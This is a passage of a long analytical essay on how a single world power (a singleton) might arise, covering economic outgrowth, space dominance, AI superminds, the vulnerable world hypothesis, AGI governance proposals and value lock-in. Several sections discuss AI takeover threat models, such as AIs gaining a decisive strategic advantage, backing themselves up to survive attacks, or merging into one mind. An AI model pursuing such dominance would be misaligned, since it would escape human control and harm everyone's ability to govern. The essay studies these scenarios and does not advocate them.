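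| Years | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula makes the leader's output infinite four months later, so it must stop holding before then. The leader outgrows everyone else only if growth accelerates for long enough before reaching physical limits. Davidson estimates that for this to happen, output would eventually have to double every couple of years, and he thinks a doubling time of weeks is plausible with the best possible technology.

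The example treats the rest of the world as one economy because countries that trade grow together. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so it would be outgrown if the other three quarters formed a trading bloc. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. He presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since a share of one quarter cannot itself rise eightfold.

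A country that stopped trading would lose essential supplies. No country can make advanced chips alone, and America would have to reproduce all the progress of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson doesn't think this would necessarily stop the leading country. If a complete break cut every country's output to a third, each would keep the same share of the world's output, and an economy that doubled every few weeks would soon recover. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to get terms of trade that kept it ahead.

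Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during the twentieth century, and they can buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are also outside America. American AI companies would compete to sell advice to, say, German manufacturers, who would build the new robots in Germany and use them to build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales, and he doubts it would unless a small group had seized power or the country was acting with its allies against authoritarian states. Existing controls on chip exports might grow into such a policy.

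A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected much less copying once AI systems had replaced the human staff of AI companies, because there would be no employees who knew the secrets to bribe or recruit. The leader's AI would also defend it better against hackers. The commenter thought that even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start, probably years but possibly months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This argument addresses spying better than exports, since a robot exported to a German factory could still be copied, and a small country that refused to export would have very little to grow with.

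A bloc's success might also encourage its members to split. If 51 of 100 equal economies joined together and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson finds this objection interesting, but thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of it from breaking away. Even if a shared ideology did hold a bloc together, the bloc would not be a singleton if its members could leave.

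Davidson even thinks it plausible, though unlikely, that one company could outgrow the world. Suppose it had the only advanced AI and had acquired $1 trillion worth of factories and robots. If that capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. Davidson originally estimated that soon after AI reached human level, such capital would take about a year to double, which would be far too slow. He later added that faster doubling is more plausible once AI has had time to improve itself. The government would also have to let this happen.

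### Sunlight, rockets and nuclear weapons

An economic lead gained through better technology might be temporary, because the leader would eventually run out of things to discover and others could catch up. Space resources could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would keep its advantage even after rivals matched its technology. If countries claimed resources in proportion to their economies, they would only make their existing shares permanent. If early arrival brought large advantages, a country with 60 percent of world output might take more than 90 percent of the solar system. Either result could be a form of lock-in, and the proportional division would not require a singleton.

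Davidson returned to the subject in a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast with Avi Parrack, who had studied space expansion at Forethought. They discussed why the American company SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its very large reusable rocket, is flying. They also discussed whether the United States could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space.

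The episode also covered the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile-defence system. They would have to hit a missile in the first few minutes after launch, while its engines were still burning. At any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the planet, so the system would need a large number, which cheap launches would make more affordable. A rocket carrying a satellite is vulnerable in much the same way as it climbs, so enough interceptors could in principle stop a rival from launching anything.

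According to the podcast, rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Strikes on launch sites look particularly hard to rule out, because a country can have thousands of satellites but launch them from only a few places. But a direct attack on American soil could start the war the rival most wanted to avoid.

Even a country that had outgrown everyone else would face its rivals' nuclear weapons. Parrack and Davidson discussed whether dominance in space could break this deterrent. Orbiting interceptors would not be enough on their own, since bombers and cruise missiles stay inside the atmosphere. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. The world he forecasts would stay multipolar partly because of its strongest member's restraint, which seems less secure than a world where no country has the capability.

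China could pull ahead on Earth during a rapid expansion of automated industry, and the podcast considers whether American strength in space could make up for that. The first country to industrialise space would get scarce orbital positions and more opportunities to improve its designs. Once it could build with material already in space, it would no longer have to launch that mass from Earth. These possibilities could affect a bargain between the two countries even without a confrontation or a space race.

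Millidge thinks the launch of probes to other stars could give one power a second opportunity to become dominant, the first being the creation of superhuman AI. If one AI controlled most of the sun's energy but couldn't or wouldn't destroy its rivals, it might still prevent them from sending out probes. He estimates that it would have to keep this up for thousands or perhaps millions of years, until its colonies in distant galaxies were too well established to dislodge. Many powers could then exist around our sun while the descendants of only one filled the rest of the reachable universe.

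### Later routes to a singleton

Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader from outgrowing them. Millidge thinks such resistance would be the main obstacle to the leader's dominance. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player with more land gets more people and science, which makes it easier to take more land. Against the computer, an early lead tends to grow until nobody can stop it. But in games among several people, the weaker players join forces against the leader, as states often do, and in his experience the players usually end up in two large coalitions of nearly equal strength. He expects AIs that emerged at about the same time to behave similarly, unless growth were extremely fast. But human players risk losing only a game, and they usually play to win. AIs might accept second place if resisting risked destruction, or sell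 their support to the leader.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how a lead of a few days might still upset such a balance. Suppose that two projects go through the first takeoff a few days apart, and neither can overpower the other. Their AIs then do research thousands or millions of times as fast as people can. If one project makes another major breakthrough, perhaps from emulated human minds to much more capable artificial ones, it might develop and use the new technology before its rival gets there. This second transition could give it the decisive advantage that neither project gained from the first.

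For this to happen, a large breakthrough must remain after the first takeoff, and it must come quickly even by the standards of that time. Research must also have sped up more than copying and spying. If a rival could steal the design within an hour, a lead of several days would shrink to an hour. It would also help the rival if both sides saw the breakthrough coming and prepared for it, although a race to prepare might bring it closer.

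Bostrom adds that the winner might be more willing to attack than a human government would be. Digital minds could keep backups in many places. An enemy that killed nine tenths of the minds might achieve very little, because the survivors could restore the dead and rebuild their cities. This depends on the backups surviving. A defender who knew about them would try to find them first, or threaten something that the attackers couldn't restore, such as control over their own computers.

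A second possible route is the growth of larger and more unified organisations. Firms and states have trouble growing indefinitely partly because their members have their own goals, so managers have to watch employees and rulers have to worry about generals. A group of copied minds that shared an aim, and would sacrifice themselves for it, would avoid many of these problems. Bostrom and others call such a group a superorganism. It could keep secrets better than a human conspiracy and would have little reason to fear a coup, so it might grow well beyond the size at which human organisations become unwieldy.

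The advantage of size would lead to a single power only if it kept increasing up to the scale of the whole world. If a superorganism with a billion members was as efficient as one with ten billion, several could coexist. Copies might also diverge as they had different experiences, and one successful forgery or hidden fault could affect every member at once. Perfect loyalty within each superorganism wouldn't reconcile it with the others. It might make war between them easier, since none would have to worry about deserters or protests.

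Rival powers could instead form a singleton by treaty. This would bring the benefits of coordination that Bostrom described in 2005 and give the parties time to check new AI designs before using them. A power that mainly wanted a comfortable and secure existence should prefer a guaranteed share of the universe's resources to a gamble for all of them, because even a small share would be far more than it needed. A power that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would be harder to satisfy.

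The parties would have to agree on the shares and overcome the problems of verification and trust that Assadi describes. Each might also hold out for better terms, especially if it expected to grow stronger. The enforcer would need the power to overrule every member, so a state willing to sign an ordinary treaty may still refuse to create an enforcer it could never resist. Proposals for governing without such an enforcer avoid this difficulty, but they also give up the guarantee.

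### Whether cheap communication would merge minds

In a later essay, Millidge questions whether powerful AIs would remain separate. People exchange roughly a word a second, and listeners often misunderstand. AIs might share their internal states directly, as fast as computers exchange data. They could also copy skills from one another or borrow parts of another mind for a task. An AI then wouldn't have to contain everything it needed, and the boundaries between AIs might matter less and less. At the extreme, they would form one "supermind" with an enormous number of temporary parts.

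Like other singletons, such a mind could contain variety. The human body's neurons, liver cells and immune cells are more specialised than most bacteria, but they no longer reproduce independently. Similarly, a supermind might run millions of specialists without letting any of them choose its own goals or keep its own resources. Millidge thinks real independence requires some part of a mind that the larger mind cannot rewrite.

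Strong competition wouldn't necessarily produce a supermind. In biology, a strategy's success often depends on what others are doing. When a predator becomes very common, it runs short of prey, and the surviving prey evolve defences against it. This keeps many species in existence, and stronger selection can make the balance more stable. But Millidge sees a danger in any trait that helps its owner no matter what others do. Intelligence could be such a trait if a more intelligent mind could carry out every strategy open to a less intelligent one, and more. It could then create its own specialists for every role and wouldn't need independent minds.

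Millidge calls the remaining value of independence the "internalization gap", the benefits of separate minds that one larger mind cannot reproduce inside itself. There are several reasons to expect such a gap. Intelligence uses energy and equipment, so a simpler mind may do some jobs with less of both. Some advantages come from holding a position and can't be gained through knowledge alone, just as people who know how a president won office still can't issue orders as president. Minds with different aims may also explore ideas that a single mind would neglect, although the larger mind could perhaps get much of this benefit by temporarily freeing some of its parts.

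Easy communication also makes it simpler for a mind to trade with others without absorbing them. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist partly because finding suppliers and negotiating contracts takes time and money. If AIs could do both almost instantly, they might have less reason to combine. Millidge accepts that it is unclear whether easy communication would favor merging or trading more.

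Communication also does little to resolve conflicting goals. Two AIs could exchange every memory they had and still want the same galaxies for different purposes. To merge, they would need to agree on what the combined mind would value and trust that it would actually have those values, which raises most of the same problems as a treaty. *Paths to singleton* assumes that an intelligence that doesn't act as though it had meaningful goals is either irrelevant or a resource that some other agent can control. If so, AIs with weak goals could be easy to absorb, while the few with strong goals might remain separate for a long time.

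Within the solar system, distance would do little to keep minds independent. Signals take hours to reach the outer planets, but European empires once governed colonies that letters took months to reach. Independence is much easier to keep between distant stars and galaxies, and the expansion of the universe will eventually carry some regions beyond any possible contact. Millidge points out that even then, perfectly reliable copies of a supermind might keep pursuing its original values for billions of years. Those values might be as locked in as under a single government, even though nobody could enforce them across the gap.

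### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom considers whether a power supreme on Earth would also be supreme beyond it. The "cosmic host" is his term for the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail across the cosmos. Its members might include superintelligences built by other civilisations, whoever runs our world if it is a computer simulation, or divine beings. They need not form a singleton, since several powers might have settled on common norms.

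Some of these beings could affect us directly. The operators of a simulation could presumably change it or switch it off, so an AI that controlled everything in the simulated universe couldn't prevent threats to its existence and would not meet Bostrom's own standard for a singleton. Civilisations too far away to reach us don't reduce a local singleton's power, but Bostrom thinks they might still matter if distant agents can work out what others like them would do and adjust their own behaviour in response.

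He argues that people may have moral and prudential reasons to build an AI that respects the host's norms and is a good citizen of the wider cosmos. Someone who moves to an inhabited country should give some weight to its customs, and an AI concerned only with human interests might be like a newcomer who ignores them. The prudential reason is that the host may be much more powerful than anything we build.

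Nobody has observed such a host, and the arguments for one rely on the size of the universe, the possibility that we live in a simulation, or religion. Even if one exists, we know very little about what it wants, and trying to please one possible host could offend another. Bostrom recommends humility rather than detailed rules. An AI unsure whether it had superiors might treat weaker beings well in case stronger ones were judging it by the same standard, but it might also conclude that nobody was watching.

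## From 2019: governing a world with no highest authority

If power stays divided, some inventions might be too dangerous for a world where nobody is in charge. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom concludes that surviving them might require giving states much more power over individuals, and some global institution much more power over states. Others have looked for less demanding arrangements.

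### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Balls can't be put back, because we can't un-invent a technology.

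Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he couldn't know that a bomb would need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the American government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. After the loss of a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and executed people on the spot for keeping them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, societies fall apart until nobody can make a bomb.

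The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone abhors.
2. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
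3. People's motives vary as widely as they do now. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

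Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be a Type-1 vulnerability in his scheme, meaning the danger would come from individuals or small groups. The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still create this kind of vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a disease that killed billions, one successful group would be enough to devastate civilization.

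A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors, usually states, a reason to do something devastating. Late in the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to destroy all the other's missile submarines, so neither could strike first without suffering terrible retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have suffered fairly little damage. Two governments that preferred peace could then have gone to war because each feared the other was about to attack.

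In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have a reason to do a little damage, though none could do much alone. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees.

Type-0 covers disasters caused by bad luck. In 1954, American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb test to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake might one day hide a danger that destroys the planet. Bostrom uses this category only if a well-coordinated world would also have gone ahead. If scientists knew of a 1 percent risk of disaster and ran the test for fear that an enemy would do so first, the case would be Type-2a.

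Type-2a is the most specific to a multipolar world, since a singleton would have no rival to strike first. The other types could also trouble a singleton, although it might handle them more easily.

### Policing people and governing states

Bostrom considers some milder remedies before the drastic ones. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, but avoiding particular lines of research makes sense. Making people less destructive would help less than one might expect. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation with a new weapon is unknown, and is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Halving the number of willing attackers changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. The probability of that is log 2 / log 100,000, or about 6 percent. Bostrom's rough estimate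 of the reduction in Type-1 risk is 5 or 10 percent.

Greater altruism would do little about Type-2b vulnerabilities either. Bostrom suspects that the chance to save less than 1 percent of annual income might tempt half of humanity into an action that would be ruinous if that many people took it.

He therefore turns to preventive policing. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, about eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive if each of those eight destroyed a city. But if a single success could kill everyone, the police could miss no more than about one attacker in 800,000 for humanity to have a 99 percent chance of survival.

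No police force comes close to this, so Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. Software and other people monitor the officers. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 percent of world output.

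Monitoring citizens does not stop a state that has its own reasons to attack. It could make war worse, because governments with tight control over their people can tax and conscript more of them. For Type-2a vulnerabilities, Bostrom wants an institution that could order every state to give up a weapon, inspect them all and enforce the order. It would also have to deal with any state that refused to monitor its own citizens, since one unmonitored laboratory could release a disease that kills billions.

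Bostrom doubts there would be time to respond if we waited until a particular danger came into view. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how to use it for mass murder. Governments can also disagree for decades about a danger that they all acknowledge. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and punish violators, with no veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted them gone first. The plan failed, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

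Bostrom requires only that police be able to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, and that the global institution be able to handle disputes that could devastate civilisation. In principle, that institution could leave trade, religion and most law to its members. But like the specialist singleton that Grace's reading group discussed, it would have to be stronger than anyone it might need to stop, so it would at least come very close to meeting Bostrom's 2005 definition of a singleton. He also accepts that, for this argument, one superpower would be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. The paper therefore argues more directly for a singleton than the phrase "global governance" suggests.

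### What the protection could cost

Bostrom says little about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. But he concedes that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who thought that everything they did was on record might also become timid and conventional. He repeats his earlier warning that a world government would expose all of civilisation to the failure of a single institution.

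He suggests that states could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. This would save time in an emergency, but he admits it would make oppression more likely, because anyone who came to power could switch it on.

Errors would be a serious problem even under an honest government. If the software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, then among 8 billion people it would flag 8 million innocent people to find 8,000 attackers, or a thousand for each attacker. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were lost, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Officers could question most of the suspects without arresting them, but a government that wanted to search an opponent's house would usually have an excuse.

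The police and officials come from the same population that contains the apocalyptic residual, so a system that could stop every private mass murderer would be extremely dangerous if a would-be mass murderer ran it. This isn't a remote worry, because governments killed far more people in the twentieth century than terrorists did.

The risk of permanent tyranny is an even stronger objection, because Bostrom sets his threshold for devastation well short of extinction. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the population recovered within two or three centuries. A world tyranny with nearly perfect surveillance might never end. Someone who cares mainly about the very long run could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject the remedy, unless black balls were likely to cause extinction or something equally permanent. Bostrom chose the low threshold because even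 people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. His reasoning seems right for surveillance that a later generation could remove, but it is much less convincing for a government that could never be removed.

### Making defence easier

Technology might instead protect people directly. Bostrom supports "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Ideally, for example, a way of detecting outbreaks would arrive before a new way of causing them. But he doesn't think this is enough by itself. There may be no adequate protection against some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, and the vulnerability would then last as long as people knew how to make them.

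Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects more from defence. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls his approach "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or differential. He argues that the balance between attack and defence affects how people can govern themselves. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to conquer, which helped its cantons keep much local power. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who could then threaten them too. Buterin wants inventors to concentrate on defences that work without a central authority deciding who is dangerous.

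Many of his examples are defenses against disease, such as air filters, ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, and faster tests and vaccines. Suppose each person with a new disease would normally infect three others. If filters and better ventilation prevented 70 percent of infections, each would infect 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would die out. This would work regardless of who released the disease or why, and without requiring anyone to wear a camera. He makes similar proposals for software, where mathematical proofs can rule out whole classes of faults, and for public debate.

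Filters would not protect against bombs, and they could fail against a very contagious disease. By the same arithmetic, if each patient would normally infect ten others, the filters would have to prevent more than 90 percent of infections. Building owners also have too little reason to pay for good filters, since a filter in one building partly protects strangers elsewhere.

A strong defensive advantage is one of the conditions that Assadi thought could prevent an evolutionary future, so Buterin's programme might help with slow competition as well as sudden disaster. But easier defence would protect dictators from foreign armies as well as free towns from dictators, so whether it favours liberty depends on who already controls each defended territory. Buterin is also unsure that defence would be enough for AI. He worries that a world of many competing AI systems might be unstable, because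 one could get far ahead of the rest.

People could use a mix of Buterin's remedy and Bostrom's. Defence weakens the case for a panopticon, even if it can't eliminate it, because the police don't have to deal with dangers that filters or secure software can handle. Once people had done all they could with defence, they would also have a better idea of which dangers remained.

### Four arrangements for advanced AI

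More recent proposals mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. Four kinds of arrangement would govern it without setting up a world government, at least on paper.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more companies developing AGI while investors all over the world buy their shares. A government sets the rules for responsible development, the companies strengthen their own oversight, and safeguards protect investors from expropriation. Countries can add whatever international agreements are desirable and feasible. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or more precisely something the status quo imperfectly resembles, and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. It has the advantage of using existing institutions. A pension fund in Brazil that owned part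 of the leading company would also have less reason to want it to fail.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers governments developing AGI together. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* attributes most of the expected benefit to the project having a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Its preferred model is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. A Forethought interview describes this approach as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a science project. Forethought tentatively judges such a project feasible and desirable, but published most of the series as work in progress that it doesn't currently plan to continue.

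Deterrence involves no common institution. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a state which saw a rival about to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps starting with hacking and ending with bombing. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying to dominate. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while this threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so it works only if rivals can find the project in time and are still able to damage it.

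Finally, powers could make commitments that are explicitly temporary. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin suggests a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, as a fallback if legal liability for harm from AI proves too weak. Large AI machines would contain a chip that stopped them unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover all the machines or none, so the bodies couldn't favour anyone by letting only some machines run.

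| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can leave | What is enforced | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Shareholders, boards and the host government | Investors, by selling their shares | Property rights and the host's safety rules | No set end |
| International AGI project | Member governments | Members, if the treaty allows it | The monopoly and the limits on the leading member | By treaty, or when rivals catch up |
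| Deterrence | Each state for itself | Any state that can hide or protect its project | A ban on seeking dominance | When sabotage stops working |
| Temporary commitment | The parties, when they sign and when they renew | Ideally nobody before the term is over | Whatever they agreed | On a set date or event |

### Votes and exits

Intelsat at first gave most of the control to its strongest member, the American company Comsat. Comsat had about 61 percent of the votes, so it could block any major decision, but it needed some support from other members to pass one. A later agreement limited any member to 40 percent of the votes. An AGI project with similar rules might attract both the United States, which would keep most of its control, and countries that would otherwise have none.

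Foreign shareholders would be in a weaker position. If they owned 45 percent of a company, they could lose every vote, and the host government could overrule them even if they held a majority. Like the eudaemonic agents' investments, their shares would be safe only while someone enforced the owners' claims. AGI could leave the host government with little need to please foreigners, so the measures against expropriation are strongest while AGI is being developed and may weaken once it has succeeded.

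The founding of the United Nations is a useful precedent for how such votes get distributed. Matthew van der Merwe and Rose Hadshar studied it for Forethought in *The UN Charter* (2026), a rough note based on 20 hours of work, to learn how governments might one day agree on AGI. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted much of the design in 1944. When about fifty countries met in San Francisco the next spring, many of the smaller ones objected to the great powers' veto, but they had to accept it or have no organisation. The delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, and hardly any of them knew about the bomb, which would change the problem they were trying to solve. Another piece in the series proposes a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that might follow once AI did most AI research.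 Its delegates could also miss a development of that kind if they met too early, but if they met too late, the leading country might no longer need their agreement.

The League of Nations let members withdraw on two years' notice, and Germany and Japan both did. In an AGI project, the value of a right to leave would depend on whether a departing member could take a copy of the technology. If it could, its departure would end the monopoly. Otherwise, it would lose its share of the most valuable asset in the world and face the remaining members alone, so few governments would dare to leave even with a clear right to do so. A project could therefore be voluntary in law but lose no members for a century, which would make it hard to tell from a singleton.

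States can leave a system of deterrence by hiding what they do. Rivals can watch a large data centre fairly easily because it is easy to see and hard to move. But if a new method made AGI possible with a thousandth of the computing power, a state could do the work in ordinary buildings. Deterrence also depends on sabotage doing lasting damage. A rival that destroyed a data centre would delay a project for as long as rebuilding took, but wouldn't erase what the researchers had learned.

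### Agreements meant to expire

Forethought wants its project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. A time limit is an obvious way to do that, and it also makes an agreement easier to sign, since a government needn't foresee every consequence of its promise. But temporary arrangements tend to last. Intelsat's founders hoped to replace their interim agreement by the start of 1970, but it stayed in force until 1973. The UN Charter allows for a conference to review the whole document and put the question of holding one on the General Assembly's agenda after ten years, but the conference has never met. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

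In the last case most members wanted the treaty to continue. Under the Charter, any of the five permanent members can block an amendment, so those with the most to lose from a revision can prevent one. What happens if the parties fail to agree therefore matters at least as much as the date. Parties who dislike the old rules have the stronger position if the rules lapse by default, and parties who benefit from them have it if the rules continue.

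An agreement that does expire has the opposite problem. Suppose two powers promise to stop training stronger AI systems until the end of December. Each has a reason to cheat in the last week, when the other has no time left to retaliate by cheating too. If both expect that, they have little to lose by cheating the week before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to January. People don't usually carry the reasoning that far, and a promise to negotiate a new term would give both sides a reason to comply. The parties could also make the agreement renew automatically unless someone objected well in advance.

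The powers may not be equals when they renew the truce, either. If one power's economy had grown much faster in the meantime, it could ask for better terms. A power that expects to fall behind would therefore prefer a permanent deal, made while it is still strong, to a temporary one. Buterin's pause has a similar weakness, because researchers could go on improving their methods while most of the machines were idle. When the machines came back on, progress might be faster than before, and whoever had the best methods and the most chips would gain the most. A year's delay would be worth having only if people used it to solve something.

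### If they succeeded

The international project looks the most likely to become a singleton by succeeding, because a monopoly on AGI is part of its purpose. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists very different outcomes that could follow once someone builds AGI. If progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up, not much might change, and the project would be an unusually important alliance. But if AGI brought a decisive strategic advantage, the members could govern the world whether or not their treaty mentioned it, and voting rules written for something like a satellite company would become the world's constitution. The check on the leading member is therefore essential, because without it the project might only be a slower way for one country to become a singleton.

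Open global investment could also lead to a singleton, especially if only one company were involved. The host government would probably end up in charge, since it could take over the company more easily than the company could take over the government. Several companies in different countries would be more likely to keep power divided, but also more likely to race each other.

A temporary pause would give three bodies control over computing, which is far less than control over the world. They would have no army or tax collectors, and any one of them could stop the machines, but none could restart them alone. They would become a singleton only if states gave them much more power, perhaps because the pause worked so well that nobody wanted it to end. Deterrence, by contrast, succeeds only as long as no one becomes a singleton. It could still lead to one if the rivals grew tired of watching each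 other and created a joint authority to monitor them all.

Talks between the United States and China are much more modest than any of these. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, policy analyst Paul Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from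 the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The same week, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. The next AI dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News.

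## From 2022: how values get locked in, under one power or many

People interpret and enforce treaties and constitutions, and those people change their minds, lose office and die. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could do both jobs instead. An institution run by AI systems might then pursue the same goals for millions of years, whether those goals were good or terrible. The paper is about what is technically possible, and it leaves open whether anyone will try.

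### Earlier accounts

The economist Bryan Caplan had studied a narrower danger, a totalitarian government that never falls. He pointed out on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, and life in the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thought a regime survives only if its future leaders keep believing in it. But if it has freer rivals, it must let them learn about the outside world or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may weaken their belief. A totalitarian world government would avoid this problem because there would be no outside world to learn about.

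On Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he admitted this was partly guesswork. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, notes that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century, and that they could do more harm the longer they last.

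Caplan's dilemma is a good reason to want several powers, but AI could help a regime escape it. The regime might train loyal AI officials on its rivals' science and engineering, and replace any whose loyalty weakened.

The philosopher William MacAskill took up lock-in more generally in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes both his claim that society is now so easy to shape and the historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" he relies on. If lock-in is going to happen anyway, MacAskill wants the locked-in values to be open-minded rather than narrow. But he says it would be even better to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023).

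### How AI could preserve a constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's method begins with storage. Suppose a constitution and everything needed to interpret it fill a trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up about a million errors a year. With seven copies, a computer could compare them every year and restore each bit to the majority's version. An error would then survive only if the same bit flipped in at least four copies in the same year, which would happen about once in 30 billion years. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so someone able to tamper with all seven could still change the text.

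Even a perfectly preserved text has to be interpreted, and American judges disagree about what the original words of their constitution mean. The institution would therefore train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, and would store copies in several places. The AI systems doing the daily work might change as they learned, but the institution could reload the original AGI and ask it whether they had stayed faithful. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a cruder version, in which a regime keeps a snapshot of one perfectly loyal AI and continually replaces its workers with fresh copies.

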